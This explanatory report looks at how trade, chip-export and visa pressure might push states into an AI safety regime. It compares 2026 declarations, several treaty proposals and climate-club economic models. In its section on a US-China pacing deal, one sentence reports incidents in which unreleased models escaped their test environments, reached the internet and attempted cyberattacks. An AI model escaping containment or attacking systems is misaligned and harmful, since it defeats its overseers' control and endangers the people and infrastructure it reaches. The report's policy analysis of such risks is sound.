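# Can trade and talent pressure make states join an AI safety regime?

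## What is an AI safety regime, and which states are outside one today?

An AI safety regime is a set of rules on developing or using advanced AI that several states agree to follow, with checks on compliance. The rules might require companies to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, report serious accidents to a shared body, or keep training runs below an agreed amount of computing power. The definition includes checks because governments will not hold back a valuable technology for long if they cannot tell whether their rivals are doing the same. No binding regime existed in December 2026. Governments had signed several declarations that pointed towards one, and a few had proposed something firmer.

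A regime's members are the states that have accepted its rules. Many non-members of any future regime will be countries that nobody has yet asked to join, or that have no AI industry to regulate. A holdout is a non-member that has refused other states' request to join.

Outsiders are a particular problem for AI rules because frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, crosses borders so easily. A company can train a model in one country and rent it over the internet to customers in a hundred others. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can copy them. So if a leading developer is outside the rules, the members accept testing and delays but still face much of the danger. Their own companies will complain about losing business to a rival that doesn't have to test or wait, and some members may then leave. The members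 therefore have to decide whether to tolerate outsiders or pressure them to join.

### Signature, compliance and denial

Suppose the members stop selling AI chips to a country that refuses to have its models tested. Its government might sign, then secretly train an untested model in a data centre that no inspector knows about, in which case the members would have gained a signature but no safety. Or the government might never sign, but its companies might test their models anyway to win customers in the member states, which is the conduct the members wanted. Or the country might refuse everything and fall two years behind for lack of chips. The members wouldn't have changed its policy, but they would have kept a capability from it, at least for a while.

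Getting a state to sign, getting it to comply and denying it a capability are separate aims, but arguments about "pressure" often confuse them. The confusion matters most with denial, which can work against the other two. A chip ban can restrict a state's capability without persuading its government to join. It persuades the government only if the government believes that joining will end the ban. If the government expects the ban to stay regardless, the ban gives it no reason to sign and a strong reason to build its own chips.

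### Channels of pressure, and inducements

Members can press an outsider through what they buy, what they sell, and whom they admit or work with.

When members are the buyers, their tool is conditional market access, which means they let in a country's goods or services only if that country meets the regime's rules. For example, they might bar their hospitals from using a foreign company's diagnostic model until the company's home state accepts the common safety tests.

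Members can limit what they sell through export controls, which ban sales of certain goods, software or know-how to particular countries or buyers, or require a licence for them. Members might refuse licences for AI chip exports to a state that stays outside the regime. They would probably also have to restrict access to their models and cloud computing, since a developer that cannot buy chips can often rent them in someone else's data centre.

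The third channel is people. Members could refuse work visas to engineers from a holdout's state laboratories, or end a joint research programme between their universities and the holdout's.

All of these examples are penalties. An inducement is a benefit offered for joining, such as chips, computing time, aid or market access. Access to chips can be used as either, depending on where the state starts. A new licence requirement is a penalty for a country that buys freely today, while a promised licence is a reward for one that has lived under controls for years. A threat that works costs the members little, because they never carry it out, but they have to pay for an inducement that works. If a threat fails, the members must either carry it out and lose trade themselves or admit that they were bluffing.

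### What governments and companies had signed by December 2026

The most detailed text is the Paris Call for AI safety and security of 9 November 2026. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and sharing information about serious incidents. Developers promise to disclose the known risks of their models and to build in ways to shut them down, including during training and internal use.

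Much of this is loosely worded. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They will comply with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which means little in a country whose authorities have done neither. The signatories see value only in "exploring whether" a joint mechanism for handling incidents would help. The wording on verification, which is important for a would-be regime, also differs between versions. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French presidency's own text, includes verification among the tasks that need immediate results. The same sentence in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word.

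The lists of signatories differ too. The Prime Minister of Canada named six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and said the statement was still open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The later list is the better guide to the states. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI are on both lists, and Google and Meta are on neither. The United States and China did not sign and faced no consequences, because the text contains no penalty for staying away, or for signing and then doing nothing. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, judged that the call lacks teeth.

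An earlier appeal drew more governments. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 21 September, was signed by the president of the European Commission and by leaders or foreign ministers from twenty countries, including Germany, Spain, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa. The signatories want mandatory testing before release, and they ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Such an institution would come close to a regime as defined here. But the signatories also want oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Withholding chips from non-members would widen that gap, so some of these governments might support the rules but balk at the penalties.

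On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a further effort, the "Manchester Compact", to be agreed during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies. According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), it would rest on four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. This offer could become an inducement to join, but he has attached no condition to it so far. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could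 weaken the compact. Britain will also be negotiating without a dedicated AI law of its own, because the government is putting the international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has repeatedly called for AI oversight and global guardrails. These are appeals to negotiate, so no state is yet inside or outside a regime.

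Six companies (Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) signed the White House agreement of 29 September, which has no member states. The one-page agreement calls for "robust internal controls" against hacking and for partnerships with outside auditors. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reported that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, and that President Trump described it as "morally binding". Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of to the companies' leaders.

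### Pax Silica

The remaining agreement, Pax Silica, has the most economic weight behind it and concerns supply security. It is an American-led coalition on the supply chains behind AI, which include minerals, energy, chips and data centres. The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* commits the partners to shared prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and describes reliable supply chains as indispensable to that security. According to New India Abroad, Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the initiative, told a congressional committee that the defining question was "who will control the industrial foundations that make AI possible".

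In mid-November 2026 the partners met in San Francisco and signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity (Open Magazine, *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*). Reports disagree on how many governments signed. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported nine. Ten is more likely, since it is the number in both Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) and Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). Combs includes a full list with a State Department photograph: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The report of nine is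 the earliest of the three, so a late signature may explain the difference.

Some of the confusion arises because sources count the founding declaration's signatories differently. The Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) names seven governments, including the United States, at the signing on 12 December 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* gives eleven, probably by including states that joined in the following weeks. If eleven is right, at least one of them did not sign in San Francisco.

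The Pax Silica partners agreed to combat the unauthorised transfer and misuse of sensitive technology, amid competition with China. They set up five working groups and, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), imposed no immediate trade restrictions. A country could fully satisfy these partners while its companies released untested models. Pax Silica still matters for a safety regime because its partners control many of the goods that a regime would need to withhold or offer.

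### Who is outside, and who matters

No binding AI safety regime yet penalises outsiders. Researchers have drafted treaties that would do so, but no government has adopted one. The United States restricts chip sales to China under its own export law, for national security reasons, and signing any of the texts above would not lift those restrictions.

The lists of signatories still show roughly which states might stay outside a future regime. The table lists some of the states that matter most to frontier AI and shows which of the three declarations from autumn 2026 each one signed. It uses the lists from the President of the Republic of Finland, Government.nl and Combs.

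| State | Role in frontier AI | Call for Control | Paris Call | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leading developer, designs most AI chips | No | No | Yes |
| China | The other leading developer | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Home of Google DeepMind, tests models | No | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwan | Makes most of the advanced AI chips | No | No | No |
| South Korea | Makes the memory for AI chips | No | No | Yes |
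| Japan | Supplies chipmaking materials and tools | No | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Makes the most advanced lithography machines | Yes | Yes | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Hosts large data centres | Yes | No | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Is building large data centres | No | No | No |
| Malaysia | Hosts large data centres | No | No | No |

No state signed all three texts. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both safety texts, and of those five, only the Netherlands controls a critical part of the chip supply chain.

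The United States and China matter most because they develop the frontier models, and a regime without them would leave the most dangerous models unregulated. The United States comes closest to being a declared holdout. According to a headline in New India Abroad, a White House adviser "totally" rejected global AI governance. That position may be softening. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026, worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. If the United States joined, members could withhold most of the world's best chips and models from China, but if it stayed out, they would be trying to pressure the country that designs those chips.

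The main suppliers in the AI chip supply chain, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, are unlikely to build the riskiest models, but a supplier outside the regime could keep selling to a holdout that members had cut off. Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, is not a UN member, so a regime built through the UN would need some special way to bind it.

States that host large data centres could let developers train models outside the members' rules. These states also depend heavily on imported chips, which gives chip sellers leverage over them that the sellers lack over China.

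That leaves well over a hundred other states, few of which could train a frontier model soon. Their refusal to join would do little direct harm at first, though a developer looking for looser rules might later move to one of them. Some have already shown interest. Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call, and Kenya, Kazakhstan and Moldova joined the September appeal. Most have little AI trade to lose, so offers of access to computing power and expertise would probably persuade them more than threats to restrict trade.

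## What penalties and rewards have been proposed for states that stay out?

Five proposals by researchers, published from 2023 to 2026, cover most of the range of plans for penalising outsiders. They differ on who has to act first, and much of the variation in their penalties for outsiders and rewards for joiners follows from that.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. A country would earn its certificate by passing laws that meet the organization's minimum standards and showing that its regulator can enforce them. For example, the laws might require a licence to train any model with more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations), or to run a data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. National regulators would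 deal with the companies, so a state with leading labs wouldn't have to open them to foreign inspectors who might pass secrets to rivals. The plan covers only civilian AI, so a certified state could still build dangerous models for its army or intelligence services without breaking any rule.

Any group of like-minded states could set up the organization and let others join later. Members would bar goods from uncertified countries if AI had any part in the supply chain, and they might also refuse to sell those countries chips and models. They could borrow the "no undercut" rule from existing export-control groups, so that a country refused by one member couldn't buy from another.

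Read literally, the import ban on "goods whose supply chains embody AI" would come close to a general embargo. The phrase might have described a small class of products in 2023, but companies now use AI to write software and design parts for many kinds of goods. The ban would also be hard to apply, because a customs officer can't tell which model wrote the software in a car. Members would probably have to narrow it to AI services and products sold as AI.

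Countries that joined would keep their markets, and poorer ones would get practical help. The organization would monitor companies for any government that asked, which should cost less than building a specialist regulator. The home state would still impose any legal penalties.

The organization's members, rather than the organization itself, would enforce the standards through their own trade laws, much as states already do with aviation safety. Agreements of this sort usually struggle because a state that cuts off a rule-breaker loses trade while every other member shares the benefit, so each government would rather leave enforcement to others.

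In the stronger version of the plan, a state must write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. Customs officers would then block goods from uncertified countries without waiting for a minister to decide. A government that wanted to spare a friendly country would have to amend its law and risk losing its own certificate, or persuade the other members to change the rules. Trager and colleagues say this reverses the usual problem, because governments would have to organise to avoid enforcement rather than to carry it out.

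Trager and colleagues also concede that this version could collapse if one large market left. The remaining members' laws would oblige them to cut trade with that market, and some would lose more from this than they gained from membership. If those members left too, a certificate would be worth less to the rest. Trager and colleagues think these departures could reduce the agreement to its weaker form or end it.

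The authors expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for buying advanced chips, because existing export controls also depend on other considerations. China could therefore pass every check and still get no chips, which would leave access to members' markets as its main reason to join.

*How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, in Tech Policy Press, proposes a narrower version of conditional market access that applies to individual models rather than countries. Cloud providers and sites that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, would have to ensure that foreign open models had passed American safety certification before hosting them. A Chinese developer could keep its American users by passing the tests, even if its government had not joined a safety regime. This would only motivate companies that care about American users to comply.

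### A halt led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. It therefore wants states to stop developing more capable general-purpose AI, whereas Trager and colleagues would license it. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which Trager and colleagues gave as a possible threshold for requiring a licence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that many operations to train. Members would also have to ban some research and move almost all their AI chips into monitored facilities. A state with an AI industry would give up far more by joining than it would under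 certification, so the incentives need to be correspondingly stronger.

The United States and China would start together and run the agreement through a council that decides unanimously. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused with no enforcement elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues don't expect the two governments to sign the full treaty immediately. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the governments first jointly promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up secure communication channels and give advance notice of major training runs, and only later accept verified limits.

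Members would not supply advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. They would also check how their own data centres were being used, so those countries couldn't rent the chips remotely. MIRI expects an outsider's useful stock of chips to shrink over time as they wear out and become outdated. Members would also ban imports of AI services developed in those countries, partly to protect their own companies from rivals that save money by skipping safety work.

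Countries that already own many chips are a more urgent problem. MIRI would first offer them economic benefits and access to technology, then impose trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans if that failed. As a last resort, the draft allows targeted cyber or military action against facilities developing superintelligence.

States that joined could use the members' computing clusters for permitted purposes such as medical research. Richer members would pay part of poorer members' monitoring costs and give them technical help. Members have to monitor even harmless outsiders, so a small country that joined early, when there were many outsiders to watch and few members to share the work, could face a bill that was large for its economy. MIRI wants the founders to pay most of that early cost.

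A joint technical body would have to approve sales of advanced chips, so denying chips to outsiders would be nearly automatic, while sanctions and visa bans would be optional. Members need only "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against outsiders, so they would again be tempted to leave the punishing to others. The draft's solution is to rely on two states powerful enough to act without much help.

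The regime also depends on the United States and China both staying in. A departing member would have to give twelve months' notice, help to neutralise its large chip clusters, and accept that the remaining members could still act against it afterwards. Those terms could restrain a medium-sized state. If the United States or China left, nobody could easily make it follow them, and the other would have little reason to keep its own restrictions.

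Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. They wrote that in 2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt development. They hope this will change as leaders come to understand the danger.

### A coalition of middle powers

A proposal from late 2025 would have middle powers form a coalition, without waiting for the United States or China, and press both to accept verified limits like those in MIRI's draft. Middle powers have sizeable economies but no realistic chance of winning a race to superintelligence. Without an agreement, their best option may be to ally with one of the two superpowers and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it wins.

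The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Until then, governments could show they were willing to join without provoking anyone or paying for penalties too weak to work. The population threshold is harder to reach. The European Union, Japan, Britain and Canada produce more than a fifth of world output but have only about 8% of the world's people. The founders would also need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil. These governments would probably want a lot of computing power and technology in return.

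Once in force, the agreement would impose export controls on AI hardware and software for all non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. A non-member with no frontier AI would lose only its AI trade with the coalition. Members would also agree in advance on a series of red lines for dangerous AI research and a response to each. As a state crossed more of them, it would face tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. A state racing towards superintelligence could therefore lose almost all its trade, and in extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence.

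All members would impose each penalty at the same time. This is meant to make the threat predictable and to spread retaliation across the coalition, so that the target can't single out one country. The main reward for joining is free trade within a growing bloc. If the bloc grew large enough, the United States or China might join to gain an advantage over the other, leaving the last holdout isolated.

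A coalition that had only just reached the threshold seems unlikely to achieve this. Losing AI trade with a fifth of the world economy would hurt either superpower, but it would probably fear losing the race more. The coalition's membership would matter more than its size, since one that included the main chip suppliers (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) could threaten much greater losses than one of equal GDP without them. The proposers also accept that this pressure would become less effective over time. Once a superpower believed that superintelligence was within reach, it might tolerate enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and even complete isolation might not stop it.

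### Chips in return for safety rules

The Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield (2024) proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is much narrower because it uses only state-of-the-art AI chips as both penalty and reward. Belfield also proposed an International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear facilities, to check how each country regulates its frontier developers. A country without certified rules could not import the chips. Governments would also stop domestic companies that broke the rules from building up large stocks of chips.

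The United States and its allies could start with the export controls they already have. Belfield proposes first giving each advanced chip a unique identity and entering it in a registry, and later adding custody records, random audits and security features in the chips themselves. The states that export chips would enforce the controls, and they would have few companies to supervise. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, but only one to three at many steps in the AI supply chain. Checking where those companies send their chips is far easier than checking every import for traces of AI.

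States that stayed out would keep the rest of their trade, so the penalty would matter only to those that wanted a lot of advanced chips, such as states building large data centres. China already faces American chip controls, so the agreement would give it a reason to join, provided that the United States would actually sell it chips once it was certified.

The plan is weak on timing because a state receives the chips at once but has to follow the rules for years, and exporters can't easily take back delivered chips. A government could join, fill its data centres and then start cheating, so the audits and on-chip features would have to be working before exporters sold many chips. The plan also assumes that frontier models will keep needing ever more computing power. Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, broke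 that link.

Chips for Peace, which the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2024, puts more weight on sharing. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries and use their control of chips to stop outsiders from undermining the rules. The name echoes Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. The offer of shared benefits should appeal to states that a chip ban would barely affect.

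### Throttling in return for a slower pace

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) discuss a pacing deal between two countries rather than a regime with many members. The deal would limit how quickly companies in both countries develop more capable models. Goldstein and Salib wrote after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower frontier development, and after several incidents in which unreleased models escaped from their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks.

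Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten trade throttling to get a mutual deal. If China expects to catch up in an open race, it has little reason to accept limits on its speed, but a race in which the United States was holding back China's AI industry would look less attractive. The throttling would presumably target chips and chipmaking equipment more than trade in general. The paper's subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests an exchange in which the United States gives up the throttling and China accepts the slower pace.

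Goldstein and Salib previously took a softer line than this. When the Chinese company DeepSeek matched recent American reasoning models, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) recommended international collaboration. A month later, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) went further and called on both governments to back a single laboratory.

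Beijing had a recent reason to doubt that a deal would end the throttling. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for an industry-wide slowdown and asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported the hostile official response. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Some of this is surely posturing, but a slowdown combined with an open-ended chip ban does look like an offer to China of permanent second place.

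### The case against AI safety treaties, and the replies

Some critics think the United States shouldn't join any such agreement, however well its penalties are designed. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that it should keep talking to other governments but accept no binding limits on its AI industry, because rivals would catch up or move ahead in the meantime. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar point in September 2026, quoted by the Center for American Progress: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

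This is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, and MIRI's six-month estimate supports it. It is less convincing against a treaty that binds China too, or one that keeps chips from China while it stays out. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argued that people who fear losing the race overestimate Beijing's capabilities, much as Americans in the late 1950s wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead, but they think racing to superintelligence is more dangerous.

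Critics also expect China to cheat. McBride and Thierer say that countries break their commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that AI safety agreements will never bind illiberal states. A 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American security think tank, argued that the law would make American companies obey a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party made sure its own members didn't. It compared this with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear arms control.

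*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters. According to the paper, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner if both countries keep adding chips during the pause. In one calculation, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up, but only 4.4 if it had as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A treaty that freezes models should therefore probably limit the growth of computing power too.

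McBride and Thierer doubt that inspection can work at all. They argue that inspectors could monitor nuclear weapons because the components were scarce, expensive or bulky, but that checking AI would require access to models and code that no company or government would give to a rival. Belfield's figures weaken the comparison with nuclear components, since fewer companies make the key parts for AI chips than make controlled nuclear goods. Inspectors could also learn a great deal by counting chips and checking how they are used, without seeing all of a company's code.

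Better algorithms are a more serious problem for inspection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, which is below the level at which their treaty requires any monitoring. They therefore want to restrict research as well as chips, and to let the technical body lower the thresholds. Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre, so the sceptics have a stronger case against a treaty meant to last for decades than against a pause of a few years.

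McBride and Thierer also point out that people disagree about what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, even within one country. This makes certification difficult, because governments must first agree on minimum standards. A limit on computing power avoids most of this problem, because states can count operations without agreeing about fairness or free speech.

The sceptics contradict one another on China's intentions. The National Institute for Public Policy paper holds that Beijing strongly favours AI arms control because it plans to cheat and knows it is behind in several critical areas. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* describes Beijing as extremely sceptical of arms control, which it sees as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. Both expect poor compliance, but they disagree about whether China would want to sign, so neither account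 is a strong reason not to ask. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington should try serious talks on pacing because nobody knows how Beijing would respond.

A more optimistic view is that penalties might hardly be needed. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if leaders understood how dangerous a race to superintelligence was for everyone, fear of the resulting conflict might be enough to enforce a treaty. That could be true of leaders who were fully convinced, but one who thought the danger was exaggerated might accept very heavy penalties to win the race. Trade and chip pressure seem most useful with governments that take the risk seriously but would rather leave the work of reducing it to others.

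### The designs compared

| Design | Who starts it | What outsiders lose | What joiners gain | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | Any group of willing states | Sales of AI-related goods to members, possibly chips | Market access, help with monitoring | Each member, through its trade law |
| MIRI draft treaty | The United States and China | Chips, sales of AI services, possibly visas and wider trade | Shared computing, technical aid | Mainly the two founders, with a joint body approving chip sales |
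| Middle-power agreement | States with 20% of world GDP and population | AI trade, then almost all trade if they cross red lines | Trade within the coalition, shared retaliation costs | All members at the same time |
| Secure Chips Agreement | The United States and its allies | Advanced chips | Advanced chips, shared benefits of AI | Chip-exporting states |
| US-China pacing deal | The United States | Probably chips and chipmaking equipment | An end to throttling, limits on the other side's pace | The United States |

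## How large must a penalty be to make joining worthwhile?

A government deciding whether to join a regime will compare what it would lose by following the rules with what it would lose by staying out. Nobody has measured either amount for AI. Economists have worked for about thirty years on a similar problem in climate policy, where each country pays for its own emission cuts but the whole world shares the benefit. Their models give a rough idea of how large a penalty has to be and which assumptions the answer depends on.

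### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Free-riding means benefiting from others' efforts without contributing. If most countries delay their riskiest AI models, a country that refuses may still be somewhat safer, and its companies can win customers from competitors that waited. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists this temptation among the reasons that safety measures that would benefit everyone are not adopted.

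In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) used a simple model to show how much free-riding can reduce emissions cuts. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide. A country with a tenth of the world economy suffers about $2.50 of this, so it has no selfish reason to spend more than $2.50 on avoiding a tonne. If ten such countries made up the world and each acted alone, they would cut emissions by only a tenth as much as would be best for them collectively. With countries of their actual sizes, the figure is about 12%.

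Voluntary agreements improve on this only a little. Two of the ten countries could agree to count each other's damage as well as their own and raise their carbon price to $5. Both would gain, and either would lose by pulling out. But each additional member raises the price for all members, and a country that leaves avoids that price while still benefiting from the others' emissions cuts. In Nordhaus's model, the ten countries end up in five pairs, with a carbon price only a fifth of the best level.

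A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) review three decades of models that use these two conditions in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*. In the early models, typically only two or three countries join. Some later models produce larger coalitions, but only by including countries that contribute little, so emissions hardly fall. An AI regime could likewise gain members but achieve little, by signing up many governments that have no frontier developers or by asking very little of those that do.

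### How a small tariff can change the decision

Nordhaus's solution is a climate club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and paired each of four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, with each of 11 tariff rates, from zero to 10%. For each of the 44 combinations, he searched for a club that no region, or group of regions, would want to leave or join.

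In Nordhaus's model, no region joined the coalition without a tariff, whatever the carbon price. When he started the model with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and no tariff, the coalition collapsed every time.

He uses the United States to illustrate the effect of a tariff, assuming a $25 carbon price and a club that already includes the other high-income countries. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

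| Tariff on non-members | US result if it joins | US result if it stays out | Net effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | +7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | +35.5 | −8.6 | +44.1 |

Without a tariff, the United States would spend $11.9 billion a year on cutting emissions as a member and $0.3 billion as an outsider. Joining would spare it just $3.4 billion more in climate damage than staying out, so joining would leave it $8.2 billion worse off overall.

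In the model, the 4% tariff makes joining worth $52.3 billion more to the United States. Only $15.6 billion of this is the penalty it avoids. The other $36.7 billion is what it gains by charging the tariff on countries still outside, because a large importer can push part of a tariff's cost onto foreign sellers.

An AI regime that refused to sell chips would have no such profit, since its chipmakers would lose the sales. If the United States had gained only by avoiding the penalty, joining would have been worth $7.4 billion, and a modest rise in the cost of the rules could have eliminated that gain. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, which makes the club look even more attractive.

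The strictness of the rules matters as much as the size of the tariff. When the club required a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of 2% or 3% was enough to bring in every region. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5% to achieve over 90% of the possible benefit. At $100, most regions accepted the penalty and stayed out, and even a 10% tariff didn't bring everyone in. For a country that bears a tenth of the world's climate damage, joining at $25 means raising its carbon price from $2.50 to $25, while joining at $100 means raising it from $10 to $100. Joining at $100 costs the country far more, but the tariff for staying out does no more harm than it did at $25. With medium tariffs, so few regions joined the $100 club that the average carbon price worldwide was lower than with the $50 club.

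A penalty large enough to make a state license its AI developers might be far too small to make it stop building more capable models.

Nordhaus rejected a more targeted charge on the carbon content of imports because it would do little to persuade countries to join. Coal-fired power stations, for example, produce a large share of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity. A ban on importing a holdout's AI services could likewise fail, because it would barely hurt a state that trained dangerous models mainly for its own army and companies.

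### Retaliation, and states that no tariff can move

*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) compares two border policies using a later model in which outsiders can retaliate with tariffs. In the first, governments tax the carbon in their imports. This achieved only 3.4% of the extra emission cuts that full cooperation could bring, partly because most emissions come from industries that trade little. In the second, a club penalises all outsiders and drops the penalty for any country that joins. This achieved 33% to 68% of the best possible cut.

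The result depended on who started the club. With the European Union alone as founder, the highest carbon price that every other region would accept was $36, and emissions fell by 13.4%. Adding the United States raised the price to $53 and the cut to 18.6%. With China as well, the club could charge $89 and cut emissions by 28%, compared with 41% under ideal worldwide carbon pricing. A club with larger founding markets can impose stricter rules without losing members, which suggests that an AI regime founded by small economies would have to start with modest rules.

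Farrokhi and Lashkaripour chose carbon prices low enough for everyone to join. In *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, Bourany (2025) instead looked for the club that would do the most for world welfare, even if some countries stayed out. The best club had a carbon tax of $110 and a 50% tariff, and it left out several fossil-fuel producers, including Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. These countries would refuse to join at any tariff unless the carbon tax was very small. A country cannot lose more from a tariff than it gains from trade.

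In Bourany's main model, the club puts no tariffs on oil and gas from outsiders. When he extended the tariffs to those fuels, even the producers joined, and the club could adopt a higher carbon tax. The choice of goods can therefore matter more than the tariff rate. An AI regime would need to find the trade whose loss would hurt a particular holdout most, which might be imports of advanced chips for one state and car exports for another.

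In this model, retaliation makes a strict club with moderate tariffs harder to hold together, but it also lets a large enough club threaten a trade war so costly that the remaining countries give in.

### A joining rule for AI

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for AI. A state joins if:

**added safety + rewards + trade loss avoided > compliance cost + AI gains given up**

Added safety means only the safety that the state gains from its own decision to join. It benefits from the other members' restraint whether or not it joins, which is why free-riding is tempting. The trade loss avoided depends on how much the state exports, what share of those exports goes to members, and how heavily members would penalise it.

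Suppose a hypothetical state exports $300 billion a year, and the penalty would cost it 10% of the value of its trade with members. Joining would bring it $3 billion a year in added safety and rewards, but it would give up $15 billion a year in AI gains. For simplicity, this example assumes that compliance has no other costs.

| Share of exports going to members | Trade loss avoided | Total gain from joining | If it gives up $15 billion | If it gives up $100 billion |
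|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $9 billion | $12 billion | Stays out | Stays out |
| 40% | $12 billion | $15 billion | Undecided | Stays out |
| 70% | $21 billion | $24 billion | Joins | Stays out |
| 100% | $30 billion | $33 billion | Joins | Stays out |

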